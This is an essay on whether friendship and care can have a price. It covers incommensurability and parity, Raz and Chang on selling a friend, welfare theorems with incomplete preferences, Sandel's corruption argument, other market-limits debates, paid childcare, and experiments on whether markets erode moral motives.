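A price usually applies to a kind of thing rather than a particular item. A shop charges the same for every bag of a certain rice because its customers don't care which bag they take home. The £25 price of a bus pass fairly measures the transport Maya loses, because the pass is a close substitute for it. The rest of what she loses has no such price, because nobody sells a substitute for it.

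Unique things, such as a painting or a dead father's watch, can still have a price. In an ordinary auction, bidding stops soon after the second-highest bidder drops out, so the price depends heavily on what that person could afford. The owner may also sell without receiving an equivalent in Kant's sense, since she may prefer the money and still miss the painting for the rest of her life. Selling a person would be wrong even if everyone had an exact copy, so the wrong does not depend on people being unique.

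The same is true of payments for a loss. If an insurer pays a widow £200,000 after a driver kills her husband, the money may replace all his lost wages, and a larger sum might leave her as well off overall. But the money would not be compensation in Kreft's sense, and she would not be irrational to go on grieving. Whether people would refuse to give up a friend for money and whether payment would spoil the friendship are separate questions.

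Each person's company has only one supplier, so competition cannot settle its price. Suppose carers with a certain level of skill earn £14 an hour, and an old man has grown attached to the one who has looked after him for three years. His family would pay up to £20 an hour to keep her, and she would stay for £14. Where the wage falls between the two depends on how well each side bargains. If they agree on £14, the usual wage for her skills, his attachment has no effect on the price. If her agency then moves her to another client and sends him an equally skilled carer at the same wage, the agency's income and costs stay the same, but the old man has lost something his family would have paid another £6 an hour to keep.

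## Whether friendship can be measured against money

The old man's family could name the most they would pay to keep his carer, but people often cannot name such a figure for a friend. Suppose Priya moved abroad for a job that paid £20,000 a year more, but beforehand could not say whether this would be better or worse than staying near her friend Maya.

Two things are incommensurable if no common scale, such as money, measures both. They are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Incommensurable things can still be easy to compare. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable in the original, geometrical sense, because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both, yet the diagonal is obviously longer. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, points out that a friendship is better than a stick of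 bubble gum, although there is plausibly no unit of value that measures both. Many philosophers use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, which makes it easy to move without noticing from the claim that two things share no scale to the bolder claim that they cannot be compared.

Regret is not evidence of incomparability either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes someone who clearly prefers vanilla and chooses two scoops of it over one of chocolate, but may still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate. Priya could likewise miss Maya for years and still be sure she was right to go.

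### A small improvement that settles nothing

The best-known argument for incomparability starts from Priya's judgement that neither option is better. If the two were equally good, any improvement to the job, however small, would make it the better option. Suppose the employer offers another £500 a year. The new offer is better than the old one, but Priya still does not think it better than staying. So the original options were not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incomparable.

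Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Joseph Raz used it in 1986 to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and a version about preferences goes back to the 1950s.

A sceptic can reply that Priya just doesn't know how much staying near Maya is worth to her. Suppose it is worth exactly £20,300 a year, but she can judge this only to within about £5,000. Staying would then be better than the first offer and worse than the second, yet she would feel unable to rank either offer against staying. The argument therefore requires a case in which the new offer really is no better than staying, not just one in which Priya can't tell. If she spent a year abroad, learned everything she wanted to know about the job and still could not rank the options, ignorance would be a less convincing explanation, though still possible.

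### On a par, or only vague

Another explanation is that "better" is vague. Priya would clearly do better to stay if the job paid £2,000 more and to go if it paid £100,000 more. There may be no exact sum at which going becomes better, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. On this view, it is neither true nor false that going is better for £20,000 more, and the same holds for £20,500. The small-improvement argument does not rule this out, because it starts from the premise that the claim is false.

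The philosopher John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose going and staying are incomparable when the job pays between roughly £10,000 and £40,000 more, with blurred limits at each end. Near £40,000, it is false that staying is better, and neither true nor false that going is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if one of two such claims is false and the other is not false, the other is true. Going would then be better, and the limit would be sharp. Since the limits are obviously blurred, Broome concludes that there is no incomparable range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle, and Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, describes a model that allows both vagueness and incomparability. A simpler reason to favour vagueness over incomparability is that it requires nothing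 new, since everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, defends a third account, in which two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and their fields are too different for them to have been exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare them. Chang would therefore not call them incomparable, a word she reserves for things with no positive relation between them.

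Chang argues for this in small steps. She starts with a job abroad that pays nothing extra, which is clearly worse than staying, and raises the salary by £500 at a time. She holds that such a small change in one respect cannot turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. If so, the job paying £20,000 more is comparable with staying, and since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but removing grains one at a time eventually does. This is a good objection. It leaves parity possible, but a chain of small steps is not enough to establish it.

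The three views differ about what makes a choice reasonable. Chang thinks a choice can be objectively rational only if some positive relation holds between the options. If they are on a par, Priya can commit to one and so give herself a reason to stick to it. Sen's standard is easier to meet, since it requires only that she choose an option no worse than the alternatives.

That freedom can leave Priya worse off. She could take the job at £20,500, give it up to move back near Maya, and then leave again for the same job at £20,000. She would never have chosen an option worse than the one she gave up, but she would have lost £500 a year. Broome thinks this is not irrational if she has disowned her earlier decision. It would still be an odd way to live, because careers and friendships usually depend on sticking with them.

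### Raz on selling a friend

Raz bases a different argument on what friendship requires. If a billionaire offered them a million dollars to end a close friendship, most people would refuse and be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. According to Raz, social conventions make this response part of being a friend, so a person who would take the money has some other kind of relationship.

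He then asks what a friend must believe for her refusal to show such high regard for friendship. She cannot believe friendship is worth less than money, or the same. If she believed it was worth more, she should be glad to buy friends, and she isn't. Raz concludes that she must believe the two are incomparable, and that only people who believe this can have friends. In his view, someone who puts money first makes no mistake, but has chosen a life without friendship.

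Chang grants, for the sake of argument, that refusing the money is part of friendship, but rejects what Raz infers from it. Someone who believes that a friend is worth more than a dollar can surely still have friends. Incomparability is also symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable does not express a higher regard for either. Chang suspects a confusion with the sense in which we call a pianist "incomparable", meaning far better than the rest.

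A simple ranking could explain the refusals too. A person might care most about not exchanging friendship for money, then about having the friend, and least about having the money. She would then refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one. Raz accepts that this ranking fits how people behave but denies that it represents how they value friendship. Chang doubts that people would always refuse to buy a friend if they could. She imagines God offering to take your yacht and change the past so that you and another person have been friends for years, a deal that a lonely yacht owner might well accept.

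Chang's objections seem to refute the claim that friends must hold a particular theory of value, but they do not show that someone could sell a friendship and remain a friend.

### Moving away for better pay

Some people leave their friends for money. If Priya wouldn't leave Maya for an extra £10,000 a year but would for an extra £40,000, an economist might say her price for Maya's company is somewhere in between.

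Raz replies that taking a job is not the same as selling a friend. Friendship "is not up for sale", but it competes with work and other parts of life, and people may decide for themselves how to balance them. Taking cash for not seeing a friend has a different meaning. Similarly, many people who accept higher wages for working with substances that cause cancer would refuse a lump sum for being exposed to them.

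The economist could answer that the result is the same, since Priya has more money and sees less of Maya. But the job also brings new work, new colleagues and a new city, so the lowest salary she would accept reflects all of these as well as the lost time with Maya. If she expected to hate the work, she would ask for more, even though Maya's company would matter to her just as much. Moving also need not end the friendship, because she can phone and visit.

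Suppose the billionaire paid Priya £20,000 a year to live abroad, with no job attached, and let her talk to Maya whenever she liked. Many people would find the offer strange but would not think Priya betrayed Maya by accepting it. They would probably judge her differently if he paid the same amount on condition that she never spoke to Maya again. So the purpose of the payment seems to matter more than whether it comes as cash or salary. Raz also allows that some career moves show disloyalty, as Priya's might if she left for an extra £500 the week Maya's husband was dying.

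### Larger sums and urgent needs

Raz's position becomes harder to defend as the billionaire raises his offer. It would be surprising if accepting £10 million proved that Priya had never been Maya's friend. Chang makes the position more plausible by taking "money" to mean only what she calls mere market goods, such as cars, cruises and fine meals. But Priya could use £10 million to make her children secure for life or to pay for medical treatment that saved many strangers. Refusing the money might then show a lack of concern for other people as much as loyalty to Maya.

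An urgent need can have the same effect with a much smaller sum. Suppose Priya's mother will die without an £80,000 operation, and the billionaire offers Priya exactly that to end her friendship with Maya. Accepting would not show that Priya was incapable of friendship, and Maya might urge her to do it. Nor would it show what the friendship was worth. Priya might refuse £79,000 because it would not pay for the operation. If the hospital raised its fee to £90,000, her "price" would rise by £10,000, although the friendship had not changed.

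Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher who thinks friendship and money are incomparable, argues that a choice between a mother's life and a friendship depends on what we owe each person, not on how the life and the friendship compare on a common scale. Chang agrees that there may be no such scale, but replies that we can still judge one thing better than another.

Chang's own account of friendship and money fits these cases better than Raz's. She calls a friendship "emphatically better" than a sum of money if it is better and would stay better however much money was added. A close friendship can meet this test even if a casual one doesn't. She describes a friendly but awkward acquaintance with a butcher, which has some value but less than a million dollars' worth of goods. If she is right, a close friendship could be comparable with luxuries and still have no price, because no quantity of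 luxuries would match its value.

### The welfare theorem with incomplete preferences

Preferences are complete if, for any two bundles, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) stresses that completeness is an assumption about how people behave, not just a mathematical convenience. Priya's preferences are incomplete if going and staying are incomparable or on a par. A weak form of the first welfare theorem still holds when preferences are incomplete.

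In the weak form, an outcome is efficient if there is no other division of the goods that everyone strictly prefers. The original proof still rules out such a division, because each person's share of it would cost more than their budget. That step uses only strict preferences, so it works even if people cannot rank some other bundles.

Fon and Otani (1979), in *Classical welfare theorems with non-transitive and non-complete preferences*, examined both welfare theorems without assuming that people can rank every pair of options. Carlier and Dana (2011), in *Pareto optima and equilibria when preferences are incompletely known*, give each person a set of utility functions instead of one. A person strictly prefers one bundle to another only if every function in her set ranks it higher. They prove that, under some technical conditions, every equilibrium is efficient in the weak sense.

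The original theorem also ruled out changes that help one person and leave nobody worse off, and incomparability can make this part fail. Suppose Ann and Ben's employer lets them trade days off for cash. Each starts the month with £400 and 4 days off, and a day off costs £100. Ann has the same preferences as before, with hundreds of pounds in place of rice and days off in place of beans, so she doesn't want to trade.

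Ben spends his days off with a close friend and has no exact view of how those days compare with money. He scores each bundle of money and days twice, first counting £100 as worth two days and then counting a day as worth £200. He prefers one bundle to another only if it scores higher both times. His current bundle, £400 and four days, scores 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 on both counts, and nothing he can afford scores more than 12 on both. So he has no reason to trade either, and this is an equilibrium.

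Now suppose Ann gives Ben £100 for a day and a half off. She then has £300 and 5.5 days, which she prefers because her score rises from 4 × 4 = 16 to 3 × 5.5 = 16.5. Ben has £500 and 2.5 days. What he had before scored 12 whether money or days counted double. What he has now scores 12.5 if money counts double and 10 if days do, so he cannot rank the two. The trade makes Ann better off without making Ben worse off.

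The original proof ruled out such changes by assuming that Ben could improve on any bundle costing less than his budget. His new bundle is worth £750, so he could use the remaining £50 to buy back half a day at the market price. That would improve the new bundle, but its scores would be 13 and 11, so he would still not prefer it to the old one, just as the extra £500 did not settle the matter for Priya.

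Whether the market has failed here depends on how one defines efficiency. The philosopher Brian Hedden distinguishes changes that are "not worse" for everyone else from changes that are "at least as good" for them. The two are equivalent when people can rank every option, but otherwise the "not worse" version leads to a circle. Suppose Priya and her colleague Sam must each choose between going and staying, and an extra £500 on either side would not settle the choice for either of them.

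| Outcome | Priya | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | goes | stays, with £500 extra |
| 2 | goes, with £500 extra | goes |
| 3 | stays | goes, with £500 extra |
| 4 | stays, with £500 extra | stays |

Moving from outcome 1 to outcome 2 is better for Priya, who gains £500, and not worse for Sam, who cannot rank his two positions. Each later move, including the one from outcome 4 back to outcome 1, also helps one of them and is not worse for the other. If such moves were always improvements, each outcome would be better than the one before it, and outcome 1 would be better than outcome 4. Hedden concludes that the "not worse" principle is false.

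A more sensible test requires a change to be at least as good for everyone else. Ann's deal fails this test because it is not at least as good for Ben, so the equilibrium is efficient in this sense. *Remarks on the first welfare theorem with nonordered preferences* (1985) proves a strong form of the theorem without complete preferences, but under a stricter convexity assumption.

Incomparability alone therefore does not invalidate the theorem, but it can make the result less informative. If Ben regarded £100 and a day off as exactly equal, and each of them had some of both goods, a division would be efficient only if Ann had one day off for every £100. With his actual preferences, any division is efficient if Ann has between half a day and two days off for every £100. Many more divisions are efficient because Ben ranks fewer alternatives above them.

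### Why one number per person is not enough

Incomparability is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to represent each person's preferences with a single utility number for each option. If going and staying each had a number, either one would be larger or they would be equal. If they were equal, an extra £500 would make going larger. So no pair of numbers fits Priya's judgement that neither option is better before or after the raise. Rabinowicz allows that a list of numbers for each option might work, as Ben's two scores do. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that even a range of values cannot represent options that are on a par.

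A social welfare function that adds up utilities needs one number for each person. If some people have several numbers, there are several possible totals, and the function gives a clear answer only when all the totals rank the options the same way.

This problem can be invisible in market data. Carlier and Dana show that every equilibrium in their model is also an equilibrium of an economy in which each person has just one utility function from her set. At £100 a day, Ben behaves exactly like someone who thinks a day with his friend is worth £100. An observer who saw only the market price would not know that Ben would sell a day only for more than £200 and buy one only for less than £50.

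The economist Truman Bewley suggested that people with incomplete preferences trade only if they strictly prefer the result to what they already have. This would explain why Ben does nothing at any price between £50 and £200. It would also protect Priya from losing £500 a year by switching back and forth, because she would not give up the better-paid job for an option she did not prefer.

Cost–benefit analysis has more trouble with such people. It adds up a decision's gains and losses in money, usually measured by what people would pay to get a gain or avoid a loss. Suppose Ben's employer would gain £120 by cancelling one of his days off. Ben would pay at most £50 to keep the day, which suggests a net gain of £70. But he would need £200 to give it up willingly, which suggests a net loss of £80. The result depends on whether the analyst asks what Ben would pay or what he would accept.

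Such a gap does not prove that Ben finds time with his friend and money incomparable. Someone may be unable to afford more, or may value a thing more once he owns it, as the students may have valued their presents. Better survey questions might reduce a gap caused by how people respond to surveys, but if Ben's day off has no exact value to him, they could not find one. The same caution applies to survey estimates of what friends are worth.

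Defenders of cost–benefit analysis can reply that employers and governments have to decide anyway, and that a rough figure is better than ignoring friendship. A range is often enough to decide. A gain to the employer of £300 would exceed even Ben's higher figure, and a gain of £30 would be less than even his lower one. A gain of £120 would fall within the range, and Ben's preferences give no reason to compare it with the midpoint of £125 rather than with any other figure in the range. Someone would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether the employer had promised him the day.

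## Whether buying and selling changes what is sold

Even if Priya could name the exact sum that would make up for losing Maya, she might not be able to buy another friend with it. Sandel argues in Boston Review that you can hire people to do much of what friends do, such as collecting your post or listening to your troubles, but you can't hire a friend, because the payment dissolves the friendship or turns it into something else. A well-matched kidney, by contrast, works whether the donor sold it or gave it away. So anyone who objects to selling kidneys has to show that the sale is wrong even though it doesn't make the kidney any worse.

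Sparks makes the point about friendship more precise in *Can't Buy Me Love* by arguing that some attitudes are defined by the reasons behind them. You cannot admire someone just because they gave you money, although you can act as if you do. A companion who spends time with you only because you pay her is not showing you affection, however convincing she is. This would be true in any culture. But the argument rules out only affection given for the money. A paid companion may still come to like her client, though he has not bought her affection.

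Sandel's intermediate case is a wedding toast. A best man fills in an online questionnaire, pays $149 and receives a custom-written speech. He delivers it so well that the couple cry. Sandel thinks most couples would value the toast less if they found out he had bought it. He concludes that you can buy a toast, but buying it makes it worth less.

But the example does not isolate the effect of payment. The couple might be just as disappointed if the best man's sister had written the speech for free and he had passed it off as his own, and they might not mind if he had told them that he paid a writer to polish his own stories. The speech seems to lose value mainly because the words weren't his and he hid that. A best man whom the couple paid to praise them would be a closer parallel to the hired friend, because the payment itself would give them a reason to doubt that he meant it.

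### The corruption argument

Sandel draws on such cases for a general argument about corruption, by which he means that a sale can degrade a good or a practice. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Friendship and the practices that sustain it depend partly on attitudes such as sympathy, generosity and attentiveness.
2. Buying and selling these things replaces those attitudes with market values.
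3. Without the attitudes, the good disappears, like the hired friend's friendship, or gets worse, like the toast.
4. The attitudes are worth keeping.
5. So there is a reason not to buy and sell such things, even when buyer and seller both want to.

The second premise is true by definition when a friend comes only for the money. In other cases it is a claim about how people react to payment, which experiments can test. The fourth is a moral claim, which people have to settle by arguing about what the good is for. The argument is harder to apply to kidneys, because selling a kidney does not make it worse. Sandel would have to show that the sale degrades something else, such as the way people regard the human body. Even then, saving a patient's life might be a stronger reason in favour of the sale.

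The argument also challenges an assumption behind the welfare theorems, that people rank bundles only by what is in them. It is reasonable to assume that Ann and Ben don't care how they got their rice. But if a sincere toast and a paid one are different goods, people can trade only the paid one.

Sandel separates corruption from unfairness. If a peasant agrees to sell a kidney because his family is starving, his agreement is not fully voluntary. A decent income would answer that objection, but not the objection about corruption. If one millionaire hired another as a friend, neither would be desperate and the bargain would be fair, but they still would not be friends. Selling university places to rich families can raise both objections. It is unfair to applicants with poorer parents, and it may also distort the university's purpose, which would remain a problem even if every family had the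 same income.

Some economists think markets protect kindness. Arrow, discussing blood donation, argued that altruism is scarce, so societies should rely on it only where prices fail. Sandel replies that love grows with practice. A couple who asked little of each other to save up their love would probably end up with less of it. Sandel is convincing about affection, but patience runs out. A daughter who has been up all night with her father may be short with him at breakfast, and paying a nurse for two nights a week could make her kinder on the other five.

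### Valuing things in different ways

Elizabeth Anderson explains more fully why market attitudes might not suit friendship. In her theory, goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. A man uses his lawnmower, admires a pianist, respects a stranger and loves his daughter. Valuing the lawnmower more for its use would not amount to loving it. Some of these attitudes also depend on other people, since a person can honour a guest only in a society that shares an understanding of which words and gestures express honour.

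Anderson thinks that the right way to value a pure commodity is to use it, and that market norms have five features. Badhwar (2008), in *Friendship and commercial societies*, illustrates them with the sale of a $2 hot dog. The sale is impersonal because neither side needs to know about the other's character. It is egoistic because each side pursues its own ends. It is exclusive because the hot dog belongs to the buyer alone. The vendor responds to what the buyer wants without asking whether it is good for her. If she dislikes the hot dog, she goes to another stall instead of trying to change how the vendor cooks, which social scientists call using "exit" rather than "voice".

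Gifts between friends differ on each point. Suppose Priya cooks dinner for Maya. She makes it with Maya in mind and for Maya's sake, and they both enjoy the evening. If Maya is drinking too much, Priya might say so instead of refilling her glass. If they quarrel, they try to sort it out. Priya expects Maya to do something for her in return, but only in the long run. If Maya put £12 on the table to cover the meal, she would be settling a debt that Priya did not think Maya owed.

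This explains why paying a friend can offend her even when she could use the money. But not every payment between friends is a mistake. Friends split bills and sell each other used cars, and many would be more annoyed by a friend who never paid her share than by one who did.

### Whether market thinking spreads

Even if friends never pay each other, market attitudes might reach them from elsewhere. The political theorist Michael Walzer thinks a society should keep its spheres apart. He thinks people should distribute a good according to its social meaning, and that "the morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar". If citizens share a duty to fight in a war, for example, a rich man should not be able to buy his way out. Walzer's view is harder to apply when people disagree about what a good means, and a shared meaning can also be unjust. If everyone in a society regards nursing the old as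 a daughter's duty, keeping money out of that sphere would leave daughters working for nothing.

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argues that if people think of personal qualities as fungible commodities, they will tend to treat themselves and others as means to an end. Her concern covers market language as well as actual sales, so it extends to Becker's description of a marriage by its output, though nobody sells the marriage. Radin also fears a "domino effect", in which paid surrogacy, where a woman carries a child for someone else, leads even people uninvolved in it to think of women's reproductive capacities and children as commodities.

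Badhwar objects that Radin makes a sweeping claim without the evidence from psychology and sociology that it needs. She asks whether legalising cannabis would make people stop valuing anything else. The objection is fair, since people often keep different attitudes for different parts of their lives. An art dealer can haggle over paintings all day and then read to his children without wondering what the time is worth to him. But attitudes do sometimes spread from one part to another, so we need evidence about particular markets to settle the question.

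### Inequality instead of meaning

The philosopher Debra Satz offers a way to object to some markets without deciding what a good means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she is concerned about vulnerability, as when a person has so few alternatives that she must accept almost any offer, and about weak agency, when people are poorly informed or depend on someone else's decisions. Satz also asks whether a market undermines people's equal standing. She argues that prostitution is wrong insofar as it reinforces inequality between the sexes, so her objection would be much weaker in a society without such inequality.

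Satz's approach separates cases that the hired-friend argument treats alike. If two prosperous adults agree that one will pay the other for company, her concerns give little reason to object. They give more reason if a confused woman of 85 pays a companion who also looks after her bank card. She may not understand what she is paying, and she may be afraid of being left alone if she complains. Neither arrangement buys affection, but the woman is more likely to need an outsider's help than the prosperous adults are. A ban may not be the best help, because it can push the trade underground. Satz often prefers regulation, or policies that give the weaker side better alternatives.

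Satz later also takes up the worry about motives, in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?* (2019). She points out that because employment contracts are incomplete, employers rely partly on people being honest and keeping their promises. If markets weaken those motives, employers have to spend more on supervision, which makes markets less efficient. So even someone who cares only about efficiency has a reason to protect motives that nobody can buy. Satz adds that markets do not inevitably weaken them.

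### Four things a critic might oppose

Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, distinguishes four things critics may mean when they say that something should not be for sale.

| Term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Someone transfers a good to another person, even for free | A citizen lets her brother use her vote |
| Commodification | People exchange the good for money or something else | A state agency buys kidneys at a fixed price |
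| Marketization | People trade the good in a system of competition and prices that follow supply and demand | Patients bid against each other for kidneys |
| Privatization | A private body takes over a public good or service | A company runs a prison |

Judging is an example of a service that can be commodified without being marketized. The state pays judges, so in Agmon's sense they sell their services, but nobody going to court can shop around for a judge. Nor can a judge decide a case as a favour to a friend. Radin thought that few things could be sold but not given away, and judging appears to be one of them.

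The distinctions matter because each objection calls for a different remedy. Anderson criticises paid surrogacy for degrading the mother, and mentions both the cash payment and the surrogacy industry. If the industry is the problem, the state could pay surrogates a fixed fee and match them with parents by lottery, but that scheme would be no better if the problem is the payment. Walzer objects to buying one's way out of the army, but the problem may be letting anyone transfer the duty, paid or not. That is the problem if it would also be wrong for a man to volunteer in his brother's place for nothing.

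The distinctions also help with care. A family might have no objection to paying their mother's nurse but be alarmed when competing agencies replace the nurse every month with somebody cheaper. They object to marketization, so pointing out that nurses need to earn a living would not answer their objection.

### Whether a payment has a fixed meaning

In *Markets without Limits*, Brennan and Jaworski reject the search for things that must never be for sale. Their slogan is "if you may do it for free, you may do it for money". They agree that nobody may sell what nobody may possess. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they also accept that governments may reasonably regulate a market to protect third parties or prevent exploitation. But they deny that a sale can be wrong just because of the message it sends.

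Brennan and Jaworski's main reason is that payment means different things in different places. *The Meaning of Money* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015), an excerpt from the book, draws on sociology and anthropology to argue that money has no essential meaning. People buy dogs and love them, and collectors revere paintings they have bought. If a convention about meaning does more harm than good, Brennan and Jaworski think people should drop it. For example, if everyone in a town thinks it insulting to hire a carer for one's mother, and daughters give up their jobs to avoid giving offence, they think the town should stop treating it as an insult.

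That is good advice to the town. But as Rondel (2021) points out in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, the same test can also count against markets. If people in another town treat visiting the old as one more service to buy, and the old are lonelier as a result, the test would favour treating visits as something people owe each other, because it includes no presumption in favour of markets.

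Rondel also argues that these objections depend on the meaning of the good, not of money. Someone who knows what a friend is and how markets work can see that friendship and markets fit badly together, without a theory of what money means. Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that market symbols vary between cultures and matter less than the benefits of trade, but replies that the objection is to the stance people take towards each other. A son who pays someone to visit his mother so that he never has to see her is treating her as a chore, even if his culture regards the payment as a compliment.

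According to Sparks, one part of a sale's meaning cannot change with convention, because buying something always expresses a preference for it over the alternatives. Brennan and Jaworski offered to sell acknowledgements in their book. Sparks did not want one, because he would want thanks only for having helped. Someone who could earn sincere thanks but keeps buying acknowledgements shows that he cares little about the difference between the two. Sparks allows that what a purchase expresses depends on what else is available. For example, a widower with no friends nearby who hires a companion does not express a preference for paid company over friendship.

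Jonker attributes to Booth the related argument that anyone who accepts a market price for a good shows that they accept comparing it with other things in that way. This seems less troubling, because the comparison need not be disrespectful. Chang also compares friendship with money, and puts a close friendship first.

Some people object to a market both for the message it sends and for another harm it does. *Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* defends these objections as the most compelling kind, and as the kind critics of markets actually make. For example, if low pay for care leads people to look down on carers and then treat them badly, changing what the pay symbolises would help only if the bad treatment stopped too. Taylor (2020) argues in *Satz and Semiotics* that Brennan and Jaworski also misread Satz by attributing an objection about meaning to her.

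Hodgson (2020), in *On the limits of markets*, accepts that Brennan and Jaworski answer some of their critics powerfully, but thinks they play down the moral issues that can arise when people replace gifts with contracts. The reply to him, *If You Can Do It For Free*, states their thesis more carefully: if people may give something away, they may also sell it in a market structured in some realistic way. This version is easier to defend but implies much less about existing markets, since it would hold even if most of them needed changing.

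These arguments don't refute Sandel's example of the hired friend, because Brennan and Jaworski's slogan is about what people are permitted to do, and his example is about what is possible. You would do nothing wrong by offering a neighbour £20 an hour to be your friend, but you still wouldn't have bought a friend.

### Friends made through trade

A society that trades a great deal might still be good for friendship. According to LaRose and Storr's *Three Forms of Friendship in the Market* (2023), the sociologist Allan Silver drew on Smith and David Hume to argue that deep friendship needs commercial society, because commerce gives people the leisure to form friendships that are not for profit.

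Badhwar makes a similar argument from history. Before commercial society, custom and social rank largely determined who a person's friends and enemies were, and most strangers were potential enemies. Many people also depended on a lord or clan for food and protection. Once they could earn a living in a city, they could leave and choose friends for their character. Badhwar adds that marrying for love became a widespread ideal only with commercial societies, whereas in other societies a bride's parents have given cows or gold to get her a husband.

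She also thinks critics exaggerate the contrast between markets and friendship. Two strangers who play squash at a club may care only about a good game, and any equally good player would do. Nobody is selling anything, yet they treat each other much as the buyer and the hot-dog vendor do. If they play every week, they may start to miss each other when one is away. The same thing happens to shopkeepers and their regular customers. Some New York diamond merchants trust each other enough to close deals worth millions of dollars with a handshake. Badhwar accepts one important difference, which is that a business relationship is mainly a means to the success of the business, whereas the best friendships are mainly ends in themselves.

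The historical argument is hard to test, because commerce grew alongside wealth, cities and the rule of law, and any of these could have helped. LaRose and Storr offer some evidence about the present. In their survey, 77% of respondents counted at least one person at work as a friend, and nearly 60% said their best friend at work was also their best friend overall. But colleagues seldom buy from each other, and people within a firm usually work through hierarchy and cooperation. Friendships that start there show that paid work brings people together, but they don't show that friendship grows out of buying and selling.

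Badhwar and Sandel can both be right. People who trade goods such as bread and steel may become richer and freer, and spend the time they gain with friends. Markets would then help friendship even though friendship itself cannot be bought.

### Paid childcare

Childcare is a good test of these arguments because wages and affection often go together. Suppose Grace, a childminder, looks after three-year-old Leo for £250 a week. She opens her door at eight every morning because she is paid to, but when Leo falls, she may pick him up because he is crying. After a year she may love him and still need the £250 to pay her rent.

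The argument about hired friends shows that Leo's parents cannot buy Grace's love, but not that her wage prevents her from loving Leo. Sparks asks whether someone can give love freely while also selling a service that resembles it, and thinks the answer may depend on the person's psychology. That seems right, and it makes the second premise of Sandel's argument doubtful as a general claim about paid care. The terms of the payment may matter more than the payment itself. If his parents fined Grace for every late nappy change, she might start thinking about the fines instead of Leo.

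Anderson's list of market norms also fits Grace's work badly. She has to know Leo well, and she should refuse him a third biscuit however much he wants it. If his parents are unhappy with something she does, they would usually do better to talk to her than to move him, because moving him would separate him from someone he is attached to. So people can pay for care without following market norms. This is compatible with Anderson's theory, since she objects to valuing something in the wrong way, but it also supports Badhwar's claim that market norms come in degrees.

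Leo's parents do not express contempt for parental care by paying Grace to look after him, either. If they both have to work, they are not choosing her care over their own. It would be different if they were free all day and paid her so that they hardly had to see him, but the problem would then be how little they wanted to see their son. They would be no better as parents if his grandmother looked after him for free.

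Payment is more likely to change something if it replaces a gift. Suppose Leo's aunt has looked after him on Fridays for nothing and his parents start paying her £60. She might begin to think of Fridays as a job, and give them up for a better-paid one. Or she might feel that his parents had been taking her for granted, and be glad of the money. Hodgson's point about moving from gift to contract applies to her but not to Grace, who never offered to work for free.

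Satz's concerns apply even when Grace and Leo adore each other. Leo has weak agency because he cannot choose his childminder or explain what happened while his parents were out. Grace may be vulnerable too. If her right to stay in the country depended on this job, she might accept unpaid evenings and say nothing. Inspections would help protect Leo, and the right to change employers would protect Grace. Neither measure requires deciding whether childcare is a sacred duty or a service.

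A public nursery could pay Grace a salary and give places to the families who need them most. In Agmon's terms, her work would then be commodified but not marketized, like a judge's. This would satisfy someone who objects to allocating childcare by parents' ability to pay, but not someone who objects to wages for care. The second objection is weaker, because a wage need not drive out affection. But the change might do little for Leo's attachment to Grace. If the nursery moved its staff between rooms every few months, he would have less chance of growing close to anyone than with a private childminder who looked after him until he started school.

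## Experiments on whether payment displaces moral motives

Sandel worries that payment weakens existing moral or social motives, an effect economists call crowding out. Some researchers look for it by comparing how people treat a third party when they trade and when they decide alone. Others offer money for something people already do for free, such as giving blood, and see whether they do more or less of it. The two kinds of experiment can give different results, because haggling might make people callous and payment can weaken their motive to do a favour, and either can happen without the other.

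### A price for a mouse's life

The best-known laboratory experiment comes from Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013). They ran it in Bonn with 787 participants (Breyer and Weimann, *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, 2014). Each participant could save a mouse or take money and let it die. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) reports that the experimenters first showed everyone pictures of a mouse and a video of one being killed. The choice was real, and the experimenters bought and looked after the mice that participants saved. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died.

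Of 124 people who decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die, 57 took the money (45.9% in the published figures). Others bargained in pairs, each with a buyer and a seller, over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 26 of 36 sellers (72.2%) accepted €10 or less. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) reports that the share was 75.9% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

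Falk and Szech suggested that traders can share the guilt with a partner and, in a large market, can tell themselves that somebody else would make the deal if they refused. They also compared individual and market decisions about goods with no moral significance. In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, Szech said that the two kinds of decision differed little because nobody needed an excuse.

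Breyer and Weimann think the results support the opposite conclusion. In their view, the people who decided alone were in a typical market, because most customers face a fixed price, like a shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. They see the pairs as closer to a union bargaining with an employer. The dispute is partly about the word "market", but it matters for care because a family that hires a nurse through an agency usually faces a fixed fee too.

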